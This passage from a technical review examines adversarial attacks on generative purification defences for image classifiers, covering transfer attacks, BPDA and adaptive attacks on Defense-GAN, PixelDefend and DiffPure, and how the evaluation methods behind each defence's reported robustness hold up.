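over all the noisy pictures and all the classes. A label changes only when a picture crosses a decision boundary, whereas raw scores change a little with almost every disturbance. They therefore tell the attacker in which directions the correct answer is becoming weaker. Many real services would not reveal these scores, so the method assumes a better-informed attacker than Papernot and colleagues' attack does.

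Once the substitute is ready, the attacker runs a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack on it, sending the current picture to the target at every step. If the target misclassifies the picture, the attacker searches for a smaller change, and otherwise allows a larger one.

The researchers first tested how much the noise helped by attacking an undefended MNIST classifier. They trained one substitute on noisy copies of 100 digits and another on the same number of exact copies, then attacked the classifier through each. The adversarial examples had an average ℓ2 size of 1.57 with the noisy-copy substitute and 3.10 with the exact-copy one. A direct attack on the classifier needed 1.25. Only the substitute's training differed, so the noisy copies roughly halved the perturbation the attacker needed. This shows that the substitute matters, although the target had no generative defence.

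The attack on Defense-GAN used four substitutes, trained on the defended system's scores for seven copies of the 10,000 MNIST test digits with increasing amounts of noise. Because querying Defense-GAN was so slow, the attack was tried on only 15 digits, taking an average of 156 seconds each. It succeeded on 12 of them (80%), with an average ℓ2 change of 4.00. With a sample this small, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 95%.

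The researchers suspect that the generator itself made the system harder to copy. It removes much of the random noise, so different noisy pictures can become nearly the same cleaned picture and receive nearly the same scores, and the attacker learns less from each query. If the researchers are right, a cleaning step gives some protection against copying, although they expected more queries to reduce that protection.

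Their second attack was simpler and worked better. They trained a single substitute on MNIST test digits with heavy random noise, using the ordinary labels instead of Defense-GAN's outputs, and queried the defence only while searching for adversarial examples. The attack succeeded on all of the first 100 digits that the defended system had classified correctly. An example counted only if it fooled Defense-GAN three times in a row, because the defence's random starting points can change the output between runs. The average change was 3.23, and every example was close enough to the generator's range to pass the detection test.

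The paper also tried two older attacks on the same system, which makes it possible to compare four substitutes.

| How the attacker trained the substitute | Attack | Success rate | Average ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the target's labels, starting from 150 digits | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 7% | 6.25 |
| On MNIST with ordinary labels, four networks | One attack on all four, no queries | 1% to 18% | 1.62 to 6.33 |
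| On Defense-GAN's raw scores, four networks | Iterative, checked against the target | 80% of 15 | 4.00 |
| On noisy digits with ordinary labels | Iterative, checked against the target | 100% of 100 | 3.23 |

Feedback from the target may have contributed more than the substitute to the rise from 7% to 100%. The two successful attacks were the only ones that could check each attempt against the target and adjust, and the most successful substitute had learned nothing from Defense-GAN. The attacks also differed in other ways. FGSM takes one step, and the attack on four networks aimed for a particular wrong label, whereas the last attack tried three wrong labels for each digit and kept the smallest change that worked.

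Training on heavy noise may have given the last substitute some of Defense-GAN's behaviour. Both are meant to classify a digit the same way with or without random noise, so their scores may also change in similar directions when an attacker alters the digit. This is only a guess, because nobody measured whether their gradients align.

The researchers go too far in saying that the second attack is more powerful because the attacker needs no knowledge of the defence. To save time, they first checked each attempt against a shortened version of Defense-GAN, with 30 steps and one starting point, and used the full version only when the attempt fooled the short one. An outsider normally couldn't make a deployed system run the shortened version, and would have to send every attempt to the full version or build a similar system.

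The detector also had a large effect on the FGSM result. When the researchers raised the budget to 0.5, the repair step failed almost completely, and 92 of 100 adversarial examples fooled the classifier behind Defense-GAN. The detector caught all of them, so the reported success rate was 0%. Samangouei and colleagues' black-box accuracies don't include the detector, which is another reason not to compare them directly with these success rates.

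### Giving the attacker more training data

Changing how much data the attacker has varies the substitute more gradually. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tested nine defences from 2018 or later against attackers with 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the target's training pictures. The attackers discarded the original labels and ran four rounds of Papernot and colleagues' method, using labels from the defended system instead.

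Every attacker used the same small convolutional network as a substitute. The undefended targets were a much deeper ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and a VGG16 on Fashion-MNIST, and most of the defences used these networks too. The attack and the substitute's architecture stay the same and only the attacker's information changes, so this is a better test than comparing results from different papers.

None of the nine defences uses a GAN. ComDefend, which resembles MagNet's reformer, is the closest to a generative cleaner. It uses one network to compress each pixel from 24 bits to 12, adds random noise to the compressed version, and uses a second network to rebuild the picture for the classifier.

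The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under MIM, a multi-step gradient attack in which each step keeps some of the previous step's direction. MIM was the most effective of the six attacks against the undefended network. Mahmood and colleagues report most results as differences from the undefended network's accuracy, so the table adds those differences to that accuracy.

| Attacker's share of the training data | No defence | ComDefend | ECOC | Odds | BUZz-8 |
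|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 90.2% | 93.3% | 89.7% | 99.3% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 67.5% | 41.4% | 75.8% | 97.1% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 35.9% | 28.1% | 61.1% | 94.7% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 32.9% | 22.9% | 58.8% | 94.2% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 34.3% | 22.9% | 57.8% | 92.6% |

As the attacker's data increased, ComDefend's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 34.3%, and the undefended network's fell almost as much, from 79.3% to 25.9%. ComDefend's drop alone therefore doesn't show that it works only against a poor substitute. An attacker with 500 pictures trains a poor substitute for any CIFAR-10 classifier, so most of the attacks fail with or without a defence. With more data, the substitute improves and more of the attacks succeed against both networks.

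ComDefend's own contribution followed no clear trend. It raised accuracy by 11 points when the attacker had 1% of the data and by 8 points at 25%, lowered it by 7 points at 50% and 6 at 75%, and raised it by 8 at 100%. On Fashion-MNIST, it helped a little at every level. Accuracy with ComDefend fell from 59.8% to 22.4% as the attacker's share of the data rose from 1% to 25%, then levelled off at about 19%. The undefended network's accuracy fell from 47.5% to 13.5% and levelled off at about 11%. The closeness of the substitute therefore explains little of the variation in ComDefend's protection.

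Mahmood and colleagues suggest that the extra layers make the whole system slightly harder to learn and attack, and ask whether a larger ordinary network would do just as well. Testing one would be a useful control for any cleaning defence, because without it a defender can't tell whether the protection comes from removing perturbations or only from the system being a less familiar target.

ECOC's protection on CIFAR-10 depended on the substitute. ECOC gives each class a long code instead of a single output and uses several networks to predict the code. It was 14 points more accurate than the undefended network against the attacker with 1% of the data, but 18 points less accurate against the attacker with 25%. Anyone who tested it only with the poorer substitute would have reached the wrong conclusion about whether it helped.

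Odds and BUZz held up much better, and both can reject a suspicious picture. Odds tests how the classifier's scores change when it adds noise. BUZz passes the picture through several classifiers, each with its own secret transformation, and rejects it unless they all agree. A rejected picture counts as a failed attack. It also gives the attacker no class label, so Mahmood and colleagues left such pictures out of the substitute's training data. They say it is an open question whether an attacker could use the rejections.

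MagNet and Defense-GAN can also reject inputs, so their detectors could make them harder to copy as well as stopping some attacks directly. But in Mahmood and colleagues' tests, rejecting inputs lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, by 17 points for BUZz-8 and 21 for Odds. Mahmood and co-authors van Dijk and Nguyen had also helped design BUZz, so an independent test of it would be more convincing.

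#### Does it help to learn from the defence's own answers?

Mahmood and colleagues also tested an attacker who had all the training pictures and their original labels but could not query the target. Comparing this attacker with the one who had the same pictures and the target's answers gives some idea of how much the answers help the attacker. On CIFAR-10, the answers reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 38.4% to 25.9%, but ComDefend's only from 36.4% to 34.3%. On Fashion-MNIST, they reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 35.1% to 11.1% and ComDefend's from 41.1% to 18.5%.

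The answers helped the attacker a great deal in three of the four cases, but very little against ComDefend on CIFAR-10. The random noise that ComDefend adds may make its answers less useful, although it adds noise on Fashion-MNIST too. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker with query access also gained the synthetic pictures. Still, there is no sign that a substitute trained on a cleaning defence's answers has a special advantage against that defence, since the substitute improved about as much when it learned from a network with no defence.

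The choice of attack could matter far more than any of this. When the attacker had all the training data and the target's answers, MIM reduced the undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 25.9%, but the Carlini–Wagner attack left it at 98.6%. Carlini–Wagner looks for the smallest change that fools the substitute, and such a change rarely fools another network. A researcher who relied on this attack for a transfer test could wrongly conclude that almost any defence worked.

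The full version of this attack needs 400,000 queries on CIFAR-10, where it runs for four rounds starting from the 50,000 training pictures. On MNIST it would need 480,000, and Defense-GAN would take nearly four days to clean that many digits at the speed Samangouei and colleagues reported for one graphics card. The attacker with 1% of the data needs one hundredth as many queries but gets a much worse substitute.

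### Robust substitutes for robust targets

A substitute can also resemble a defended target by resisting the same kinds of perturbation. Djilani and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with 13 black-box attacks and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Their targets were mostly adversarially trained classifiers, including some of the highest-ranked on RobustBench.

Attacks that had worked well against ordinary networks often failed against these targets. LGV, which attacks many slight variations of one substitute, changed an ordinary network's answers for 87.39% of pictures, but only 2.17% for a classifier trained with a fairly simple form of adversarial training from 2020. It isn't possible to tell from that result alone whether the defence was strong or the substitute was unsuitable.

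Djilani and colleagues then gave the attacker robust substitutes. The largest improvement they highlight is for BASES, an attack that combines several substitutes and adjusts their weights using the target's responses. Its success rate against the most robust models rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. Across all attacks and targets, robust substitutes raised the success rate by an average of 6.49 percentage points. The advantage depended on the target having a similar defence, since robust substitutes did much worse than ordinary ones against an undefended ResNet-50.

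Even after this tenfold increase, BASES failed on more than 87% of the pictures. The original substitutes made these targets look safer than they were, but not by enough to change the overall judgement. Djilani and colleagues also found that classifiers that did well under strong white-box attacks generally did well under black-box ones. A better substitute can only bring an attacker closer to the results of a good direct attack, which itself often fails against these classifiers.

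None of these targets uses a generative model to clean its input, so the effect sizes can't be applied to Defense-GAN or MagNet, though the general point about matching the defence probably still applies. The matching substitute would clean its inputs in a similar way, as the one built by Carlini and Wagner does. Djilani and colleagues also cite earlier work on systems that process an image before classifying it. In that work, black-box attacks that ignored this step were about seven times less effective, and attacks designed to account for it easily overcame the defence.

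The two kinds of defence kept very different amounts of protection once the substitute matched. MagNet failed on every CIFAR-10 picture, with changes that would average about 2/255 per value if spread evenly. The most robust ImageNet classifiers resisted most attacks at a budget of 4/255. The datasets and attacks were different, and Djilani and colleagues' substitutes were probably further from their targets than Carlini and Wagner's copies were from MagNet. But the most likely reason for such a large gap is that adversarial training had removed many of the adversarial examples, while MagNet had mainly made it harder for an attacker without a copy to find them.

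## What protection remains when the attacker has the target itself?

An attacker with white-box access has the best possible substitute, the target itself. By the transfer formula, a defence should score lowest against this attacker.

Classifiers defended by Defense-GAN were more accurate under white-box attack than under transfer attack. Samangouei and colleagues attacked classifier A on MNIST using FGSM with a budget of 0.3. With Defense-GAN, the classifier's accuracy was 93.1% and 91.4% when the attacks were built on substitutes B and E, and 98.8% when the attacker had access to the whole system. The most likely explanation is gradient masking, as it is for the similar gap on Fashion-MNIST.

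### Why the first white-box attacks failed

The Carlini–Wagner results point the same way. That attack takes many steps and sets no fixed limit on the size of the change, yet it left classifier A at 98.9% accuracy, no lower than single-step FGSM did. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, lists both patterns as signs of masking. A multi-step attack should beat a one-step attack, and an attack with no limit should eventually succeed every time, because it can turn any picture into any other. Samangouei and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack for only 100 steps, with the constant c fixed, whereas Athalye and colleagues used up to 10,000 steps in their own attacks.

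The cause was probably Defense-GAN's search loop. Each of its 200 steps depends on the input picture and on the result of the previous step. To differentiate through the loop, the attacker has to trace each pixel's effect through all the steps, and an early step's contribution is multiplied by a factor for each later one. Over 200 steps, a constant factor of 0.9 would shrink that contribution to less than a billionth of its size, while a factor of 1.1 would enlarge it almost 200 million times. Randomness seems to have mattered less, since giving the attacker the random starting points made little difference.

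Samangouei and colleagues argue that the long search loop protects the system, noting that classifier A's accuracy under white-box FGSM was only 94.7% when the search took 25 steps. But such a short search also reconstructs clean digits less well, so the attack may have had little to do with the lower score.

### Getting round the cleaning step

Athalye and colleagues avoided the loop by approximating its gradient. Write g for the cleaning step and f for the classifier, so that the target computes f(g(x)). A cleaned picture should look much like the original, so g(x) ≈ x. A function that returns its input unchanged has a derivative of 1, and the attacker can pretend that g does too:

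∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at the cleaned picture g(x).

In Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real defence on the current picture at each step, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and uses that gradient to change the uncleaned one. Each step's direction is only approximate, so the attack may need more steps than usual, but the errors tend to average out.

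BPDA still uses a substitute, because it takes its gradients from the classifier without the cleaning step. But it runs the real defence first and computes those gradients at the cleaned image. When Athalye and colleagues left PixelDefend's cleaning out of the attack, which amounts to a transfer attack from the undefended classifier, the attack was completely ineffective.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%, slightly below the 10% expected from random guessing. Song and colleagues had claimed 46% at the same perturbation budget. Athalye and colleagues used a newer version of PixelCNN in their tests, but that is unlikely to explain the difference. They also put PixelDefend in front of a classifier adversarially trained with PGD, and the combination was no more robust than the classifier alone, which scored 47% in their tests.

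Defense-GAN held up better. BPDA reduced its accuracy on MNIST to 55%, using perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to about 4. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (Alirezaei and Tasdizen, 2022) reports that BPDA reduced its accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to 26.6%.

These figures are upper limits on Defense-GAN's robustness, since BPDA can miss adversarial examples. In the plane example, the bare classifier's gradient is (1, 0, 2) everywhere, so BPDA uses most of its budget on x₃, which the projection then discards. The score falls only to 0.232, just as it did with the undefended substitute, although a successful attack exists within the same budget. A real classifier's gradient varies, so computing it at the cleaned picture gives the attacker better information, but some of the error remains. The query-based attack with the noise-trained substitute fooled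 Defense-GAN on all 100 digits tested, with an average change of 3.23. Some of those changes may have exceeded 4, but the result suggests that 55% is too high.

Attacking APE-GAN required no such workaround, because its generator cleans a picture in a single pass and ordinary gradients work. Carlini and Wagner put the generator inside the loss function of their existing attack and succeeded every time, even though each picture had to receive a particular wrong label. The defence raised the average ℓ2 change from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

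Cleaning moved this attack's pictures even further from the originals and strengthened faint lines that the attack had drawn.

### Adversarial examples that a perfect projection would keep

BPDA exploits the way a defence computes its projection. Athalye and colleagues also tested whether Defense-GAN would be secure if its projection were perfect.

Since a perfect projection would leave any picture in the generator's range unchanged, an attacker can search the range directly, by changing the latent code z instead of the pixels:

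minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is small when the classifier mislabels the picture. The first term keeps the generated picture close to the original digit x. The attacker has to differentiate through the generator only once per step, so there is no long loop to make the gradients vanish or explode.

Athalye and colleagues started from the code that best reproduced each digit and ran 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per digit. They found an on-manifold adversarial example every time. The average ℓ2 change was about 2.1, or less than 0.08 per pixel if spread evenly. That is 1.46 times the average of 1.45 for ordinary adversarial examples against the undefended classifier.

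In the plane example, the shortest change that fools the bare classifier has length 0.22, and the shortest one within the plane has length 0.5. A perfect projection therefore forces the attacker to make a change 2.24 times as large. The factor for a real generator is only 1.46, and that includes the gap between the original digit and the closest picture the generator can produce. Real classifiers must have weaknesses within the generator's range as well as outside it.

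Yet the same attack, which would defeat a perfect projection, failed against the imperfect one in the actual Defense-GAN. This happened because Defense-GAN isn't given the attacker's code. It starts from random codes, takes a limited number of steps, and usually ends at a different code that produces a similar picture. The attack looks for the smallest change that works, so its pictures probably lie just across the decision boundary, and even a slight shift could move them back to the correct side.

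Part of Defense-GAN's robustness thus comes from a flaw in its search. The same flaw hindered Jalal and colleagues' overpowered attack. A more accurate search might reproduce clean pictures better but make the system easier to attack. The attacker could also compensate for the flaw by searching for examples further past the boundary, which would require a larger change to the picture, but Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead.

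### How a generator joins classes that are separate in the data

The adversarial examples in the generator's range could arise because the classifier mislabels a good digit or because the generator produces a picture that belongs to no class. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) argue in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* that the second problem is unavoidable for many generators, however well they are trained.

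If each class has its own manifold and these manifolds don't touch, a path from a 3 to an 8 must leave the data and pass through pictures that are neither. However, a typical generator draws its codes z from a single bell-shaped distribution, in which a continuous path connects any two codes. The generator is also continuous, so a small change in z makes only a small change in the picture. If one code produces a 3 and another an 8, the codes along a path between them produce a gradual transition, and all of those pictures are in the generator's range.

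A classifier that labels the two ends correctly must switch labels somewhere between them. The decision boundary therefore passes through the range, and a perfect projection leaves the pictures in the range on either side of that boundary unchanged.

Jang and colleagues prove a more precise version using probability density. For a threshold λ, they consider all points where the density is at least λ. If the classes are far enough apart compared with the noise in the data, there is a threshold at which this set contains all the class manifolds but no connected piece contains more than one of them. Now suppose the codes come from a mixture of n_Z bell-shaped clouds and the data have n_X separate pieces. If

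n_Z < n_X,

no continuous generator can reproduce the right number of pieces at that threshold. It must therefore give a density of at least λ to some point that the real data would produce less often, and a defence that searches the generator's outputs may return that point. Defense-GAN is especially exposed, because its search minimises only the distance to the input and has no penalty for improbable codes.

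The theorem doesn't determine where the bridges between classes are. An attacker with a small budget can use a bridge only if it passes close to a natural picture, and one between an obvious 3 and an obvious 8 may be out of reach. So the argument shows that these generators can't match the data exactly, but not how many adversarial examples result.

Jang and colleagues tested the idea on three simple two-dimensional datasets: interlocking half-moons, spirals and concentric circles. They used reversible generators called Real NVP instead of GANs. One version had one fewer cloud than there were classes and received no information about the labels. The other had a cloud for each class and learned to map each cloud to its own class. Plots of the high-density regions showed bridges between classes in the first version, while the second generally kept the classes apart.

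They then moved points 0.2 away from their manifold, at right angles to it, applied the projection, and measured how far each point ended up from its original position.

| Dataset | Average error, labels ignored | Average error, one cloud per class |
|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

If these distances are in the same units as the original shift of 0.2, the generators that ignored the labels usually increased the error, as APE-GAN did. Matching clouds to classes cut the error to 23–29% of its former size.

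Removing the bridges explains only part of this improvement. The class-aware defence also started a search in every class, so it was less likely to get stuck on the wrong manifold. When Jang and colleagues gave both versions the same number of starting points, the class-aware one still produced more sensible decision boundaries, though they judged this only from plots. They didn't test images or run an attack designed to defeat the defence. The experiments support the mechanism, but they don't show how much a class-aware GAN would improve Defense-GAN. Such a generator also wouldn't help where the classifier mislabels a good digit.

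### Letting the generator do the classifying

If the classifier makes mistakes even on the manifold, one reply is to remove it. Alirezaei and Tasdizen classify with a conditional GAN, whose generator G(z, c) takes a class label c as well as a code z and produces a picture of that class. For each class, they search for the code that minimises

‖G(z, c) − x‖ − β · log P(z),

where P(z) is the probability of drawing that code during training, and β, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the method avoids improbable codes. The predicted label is the class with the lowest result. The penalty matters: without it, accuracy on clean MNIST digits fell from 97.5% to 86.7%.

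This method also runs a long search, but the attacker can get a useful gradient without differentiating through the search, because the loss contains the picture x directly. Once the search has found the best z, a slight change in z barely changes the loss, so the gradient depends mainly on the difference between x and G(z, c). The attacker can use this gradient to push x towards the best match from a wrong class and away from the best match from the right one.

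Alirezaei and Tasdizen tested the method with FGSM at a budget of 0.3, using the same two substitute designs as Samangouei and colleagues. The table compares their results with those for Defense-GAN in front of classifier A.

| Defence and dataset | Substitute B | Substitute E | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN, MNIST | 93.1% | 91.4% | 98.8% |
| Conditional inversion, MNIST | 96.1% | 95.6% | 86.4% |
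| Defense-GAN, Fashion-MNIST | 58.6% | 47.9% | 87.9% |
| Conditional inversion, Fashion-MNIST | 77.6% | 72.1% | 41.8% |

With conditional inversion, the white-box attack lowers accuracy the most, as expected. That makes the white-box scores more believable, but it also shows how much the transfer tests overstated the defence's robustness. On Fashion-MNIST, at least 30 percentage points of the accuracy under transfer depended on the attacker lacking access to the target model.

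White-box PGD lowered accuracy slightly further, to 85.8% on MNIST and 36.9% on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial training did better under PGD, at 92.0% and 71.7%, though Alirezaei and Tasdizen took those figures from another paper. The defence's own scores come from its designers' tests, and a stronger attack could lower them. The defence also needs a lot of computation. With ten classes, ten starting points per class and 200 steps per search, a single picture takes 20,000 steps, and the number grows with the number of classes.

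Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, had already tried a faster design, which they called deep Bayes. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the picture. A generative classifier learns how probable the picture is for each label and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x).

Li and colleagues estimated p(x | y) with variational autoencoders, generative models that learn to encode pictures as distributions over short codes and to decode those codes. They averaged over ten sampled codes, so they didn't need a long search. The same model can also reject a picture whose estimated probability is too low.

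Li and colleagues tested four versions of the classifier on MNIST, using PGD with perturbation budgets of up to 0.3. When the attacker could only query for labels and train a substitute on them, accuracy was between 56% and 69%. It fell to between 49% and 53% when the attacker had the training data and the classifier's output probabilities, and to between 6% and 31% when the attacker had the classifier itself. Every increase in the attacker's knowledge made the attack more effective, so they concluded that gradient masking was unlikely to explain why they had found these classifiers more robust than ordinary ones.

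Some of the successful attacks arguably did not expose a flaw in the classifier, because many of the digits produced by the Carlini–Wagner attack looked, even to a person, like something between the original class and the new one. An attack that Li and colleagues designed against both the classifier and its detector evaded detection more often but fooled the classifier less often.

The design was harder to extend to photographs. On CIFAR-10, two of the fully generative versions classified fewer than half of the clean pictures correctly. Li and colleagues therefore ran most of their photograph tests on two classes, aeroplanes and frogs. At a budget of 0.05, the four versions kept 67% to 84% accuracy under white-box PGD. For all ten classes, they applied the generative classifier to features from a conventional network. This kept clean accuracy at about 90% and made the system more robust than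 the conventional network alone, but it relied on the kind of feature extractor they had hoped to avoid.

Li and colleagues warned that future attacks might defeat deep Bayes. Soon afterwards, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented deep Bayes and twelve other defences from leading conferences, although nearly all of the original papers had tested adaptive attacks. Against deep Bayes, Tramèr and colleagues concentrated on the most important parts of the defence and chose an objective that was easier to optimise. They needed no new techniques, but argue that no automatic procedure can replace an attack tailored to each defence.

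A defence can pass the usual check for gradient masking and still be weaker than it looks. The check exposes a flawed white-box attack when a transfer attack beats it, but a white-box attack that beats transfer may still be far from the best one available. Tramèr and colleagues claim only that the original tests overstated the robustness of these defences, not that the ideas behind them are worthless.

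### Does a difficult attack count as protection?

Another reply is that the difficulty of attacking a projection is a form of security. Samangouei et al. and Song et al. both cited the difficulty of differentiating through the cleaning step as an advantage of their defences.

Athalye and colleagues reject this argument. They say that if two defences have equally many adversarial examples, one where finding an example takes ten seconds is no more robust than one where it takes one second. They also think that a test should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power.

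Claims about how much computation it takes to break a defence often depend on one particular attack. The designers of a defence that randomly resized and padded each picture had dismissed an attack over all the possible transformations as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead estimated the average gradient from random samples, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. Song and colleagues' failed ten-hour attack on PixelDefend is likewise little evidence of how much computation BPDA needs, because BPDA never differentiates through the cleaning. Diffusion models also clean pictures in many small steps, so the same argument arises for them.

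BPDA requires the attacker to run the defence at every step. Cleaning one digit with Defense-GAN took about 0.7 seconds on the hardware of the time, so an attack of 100 to 10,000 steps would take between about one minute and two hours per digit. That could deter someone who wanted to attack thousands of pictures, but not someone who needed only one. The defender has to spend time cleaning every picture that arrives, including the harmless ones.

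## Do diffusion models protect better than GANs?

A GAN can be unable to generate some kinds of picture, so a defence that searches its outputs for a replacement for such a picture returns something else. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, blamed weaknesses like this for the poor results of earlier purification defences and built DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model instead. DiffPure at first appeared to beat adversarial training. Stronger attacks have since cut its reported accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures from 71% to between 17% and 39%, depending on how testers count a failure.

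### Adding noise and taking it away

During training, a diffusion model receives pictures with known amounts of random noise and learns to estimate that noise. DiffPure uses the trained model to clean an input x′ in two steps, and a separate classifier then labels the result:

1. Add Gaussian noise up to a chosen time t*, on a scale where time 0 is the picture itself and time 1 is pure noise:

   x(t*) = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · n,

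   where n is the noise and α shrinks from 1 towards 0 as t* grows.
2. Run the learned reverse process from t* back to 0. At each small step, the network estimates the remaining noise, and the procedure removes a little of it and adds some fresh noise.
3. Classify the picture that comes out.

For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues usually set t* to 0.1, which means about 100 reverse steps. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. A perturbation budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 0.063 on that scale, so the typical noise is about five times as large as the attacker's largest possible change.

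The noise is larger than the perturbation at each pixel, but not necessarily larger than the pattern as a whole. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by the full amount allowed, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 3.5. This is about ten times the noise's standard deviation in the direction of that pattern, which is only 0.32. To remove the pattern, the reverse process has to treat it as noise and not as part of the picture.

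Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and adversarial pictures become harder to tell apart as noise increases. They also prove that the distance between the purified picture and the clean one is at most the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. This limit is lowest when t* is zero and the defence does nothing, so the theorem shows the harm from adding noise but not the benefit.

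Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, varied the noise from 30 to 300 steps out of 1,000. Robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps and then fell. Accuracy on clean images fell throughout, because the noise destroyed details that the classifier needed.

Defense-GAN searches for the generated picture nearest to the input, while DiffPure draws a random picture that could plausibly have led to the noisy input. Two runs of DiffPure on the same input therefore give different results, and it usually doesn't recover the original. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how purifiers respond to small changes in the input and finds that they mostly smooth perturbations into consistent directions instead of reversing them.

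### A direct comparison with GANs

Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with purifiers built on StyleGAN2, using classifiers that detect eyeglasses or a smile in high-resolution photographs of faces. They tried three ways of finding a latent code for the GAN: a search by gradient descent, an encoder network that outputs a code in one pass, and the encoder followed by the search. They attacked with BPDA, averaged over several random runs, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255.

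| Purifier | Eyeglasses, clean | Eyeglasses, attacked | Smile, clean | Smile, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN with search | 97.8% | 10.8% | 93.5% | 3.4% |
| GAN with encoder and search | 99.4% | 26.4% | 93.7% | 0.8% |
| GAN with encoder | 94.0% | 75.0% | 90.6% | 40.4% |
| Diffusion, t* = 0.5 | 93.8% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 59.1% |

The diffusion model did best under attack on both tasks, although 59.1% isn't impressive when there are only two possible answers. The two GAN purifiers that used a search had the highest clean accuracy but the lowest robust accuracy, probably because they reproduced the input most closely, including the perturbation.

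However, the comparison may unfairly favour the diffusion model. BPDA assumes that cleaning barely changes the picture. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, this is roughly true of blurring and JPEG compression but not of diffusion purifiers, which noticeably change even clean pictures. BPDA therefore gives the attacker poor gradients against diffusion purifiers. A fairer test would differentiate through both kinds of purifier, which is easy for a GAN with an encoder and hard for a diffusion model. The diffusion model's lead could then shrink or grow, because the GAN's accuracy might fall too.

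### How DiffPure's robust accuracy fell

Nie and colleagues knew that BPDA might not be enough, so for their main tests they used AutoAttack and computed gradients through the reverse process with the adjoint method. This method recovers the gradient by solving a second equation, without storing every intermediate result in memory.

On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, DiffPure's reported robust accuracy was 70.6%. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same size without extra real data, from Gowal and colleagues, scored 65.2%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and a ResNet-50, DiffPure scored 40.9%, compared with 37.9% for the best adversarially trained classifier. DiffPure also seemed to handle attacks it had not been prepared for. Under StAdv, which slightly warps the image instead of changing pixel values directly, it scored 55.0%, compared with 4.8% for a classifier adversarially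 trained with an ℓ∞ budget.

#### Better gradients

The adjoint method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim replaced it with a shortened reverse process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The whole calculation then fits in memory, so the attacker can differentiate through it directly. They ran 200 steps of PGD and averaged each gradient over 20 random purifications. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 74.4% against attacks using adjoint gradients and 46.8% against attacks using gradients from the shortened process.

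DiffPure's measured robustness also depended on the attack. In Lee and Kim's tests, its accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack, the usual standard for evaluating adversarially trained classifiers, but almost 17 points lower under PGD.

They found an even larger error in the published results for GDMP, a diffusion purifier that guides its output towards the input to preserve the picture's content. Under BPDA, GDMP's accuracy was 74% to 76% with or without this guidance. With the better gradients, its accuracy was 38.4% without guidance, 24.1% when the guidance measured pixel error, and 6.9% when it measured structural similarity. The structural-similarity version had the best clean accuracy, 93.8%. As with the GANs, staying close to the input improved accuracy on clean pictures but reduced it under attack, a reduction that the BPDA results did not show.

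*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) solved the memory problem by storing only the intermediate pictures and recalculating one step at a time when computing the gradient. It also added a second loss, which pushes each picture in the reverse process away from its counterpart in the noising process. At the same budget, the attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.6% to 46.9%. On ImageNet at 4/255, it reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy from 40.9% to 28.1%. In a third test, *ADBM* (2024) used exact gradients with many random samples and measured DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 45.8%.

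#### How many purifications to count

Three different attacks had now produced nearly the same figure for CIFAR-10. However, DiffPure is random, and most researchers had purified each finished adversarial example only once, so the figure was less settled than it looked.

The randomness seems to provide much of the protection. When Nie and colleagues tried a version of the reverse process that adds no fresh noise, robust accuracy dropped from 70.6% to 39.9%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests purifiers against an attacker who faces no randomness and concludes that the purifiers mainly evade effective attack directions rather than remove perturbations.

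Suppose an adversarial example has a 10% chance of fooling the system each time the defence purifies it, and the runs are independent. The defence will usually pass a single test, but if the attacker can submit the picture ten times, at least one attempt will succeed about 65% of the time. The defender can respond by purifying each submission ten times and taking a majority vote, which would be wrong in fewer than one in a thousand attacks.

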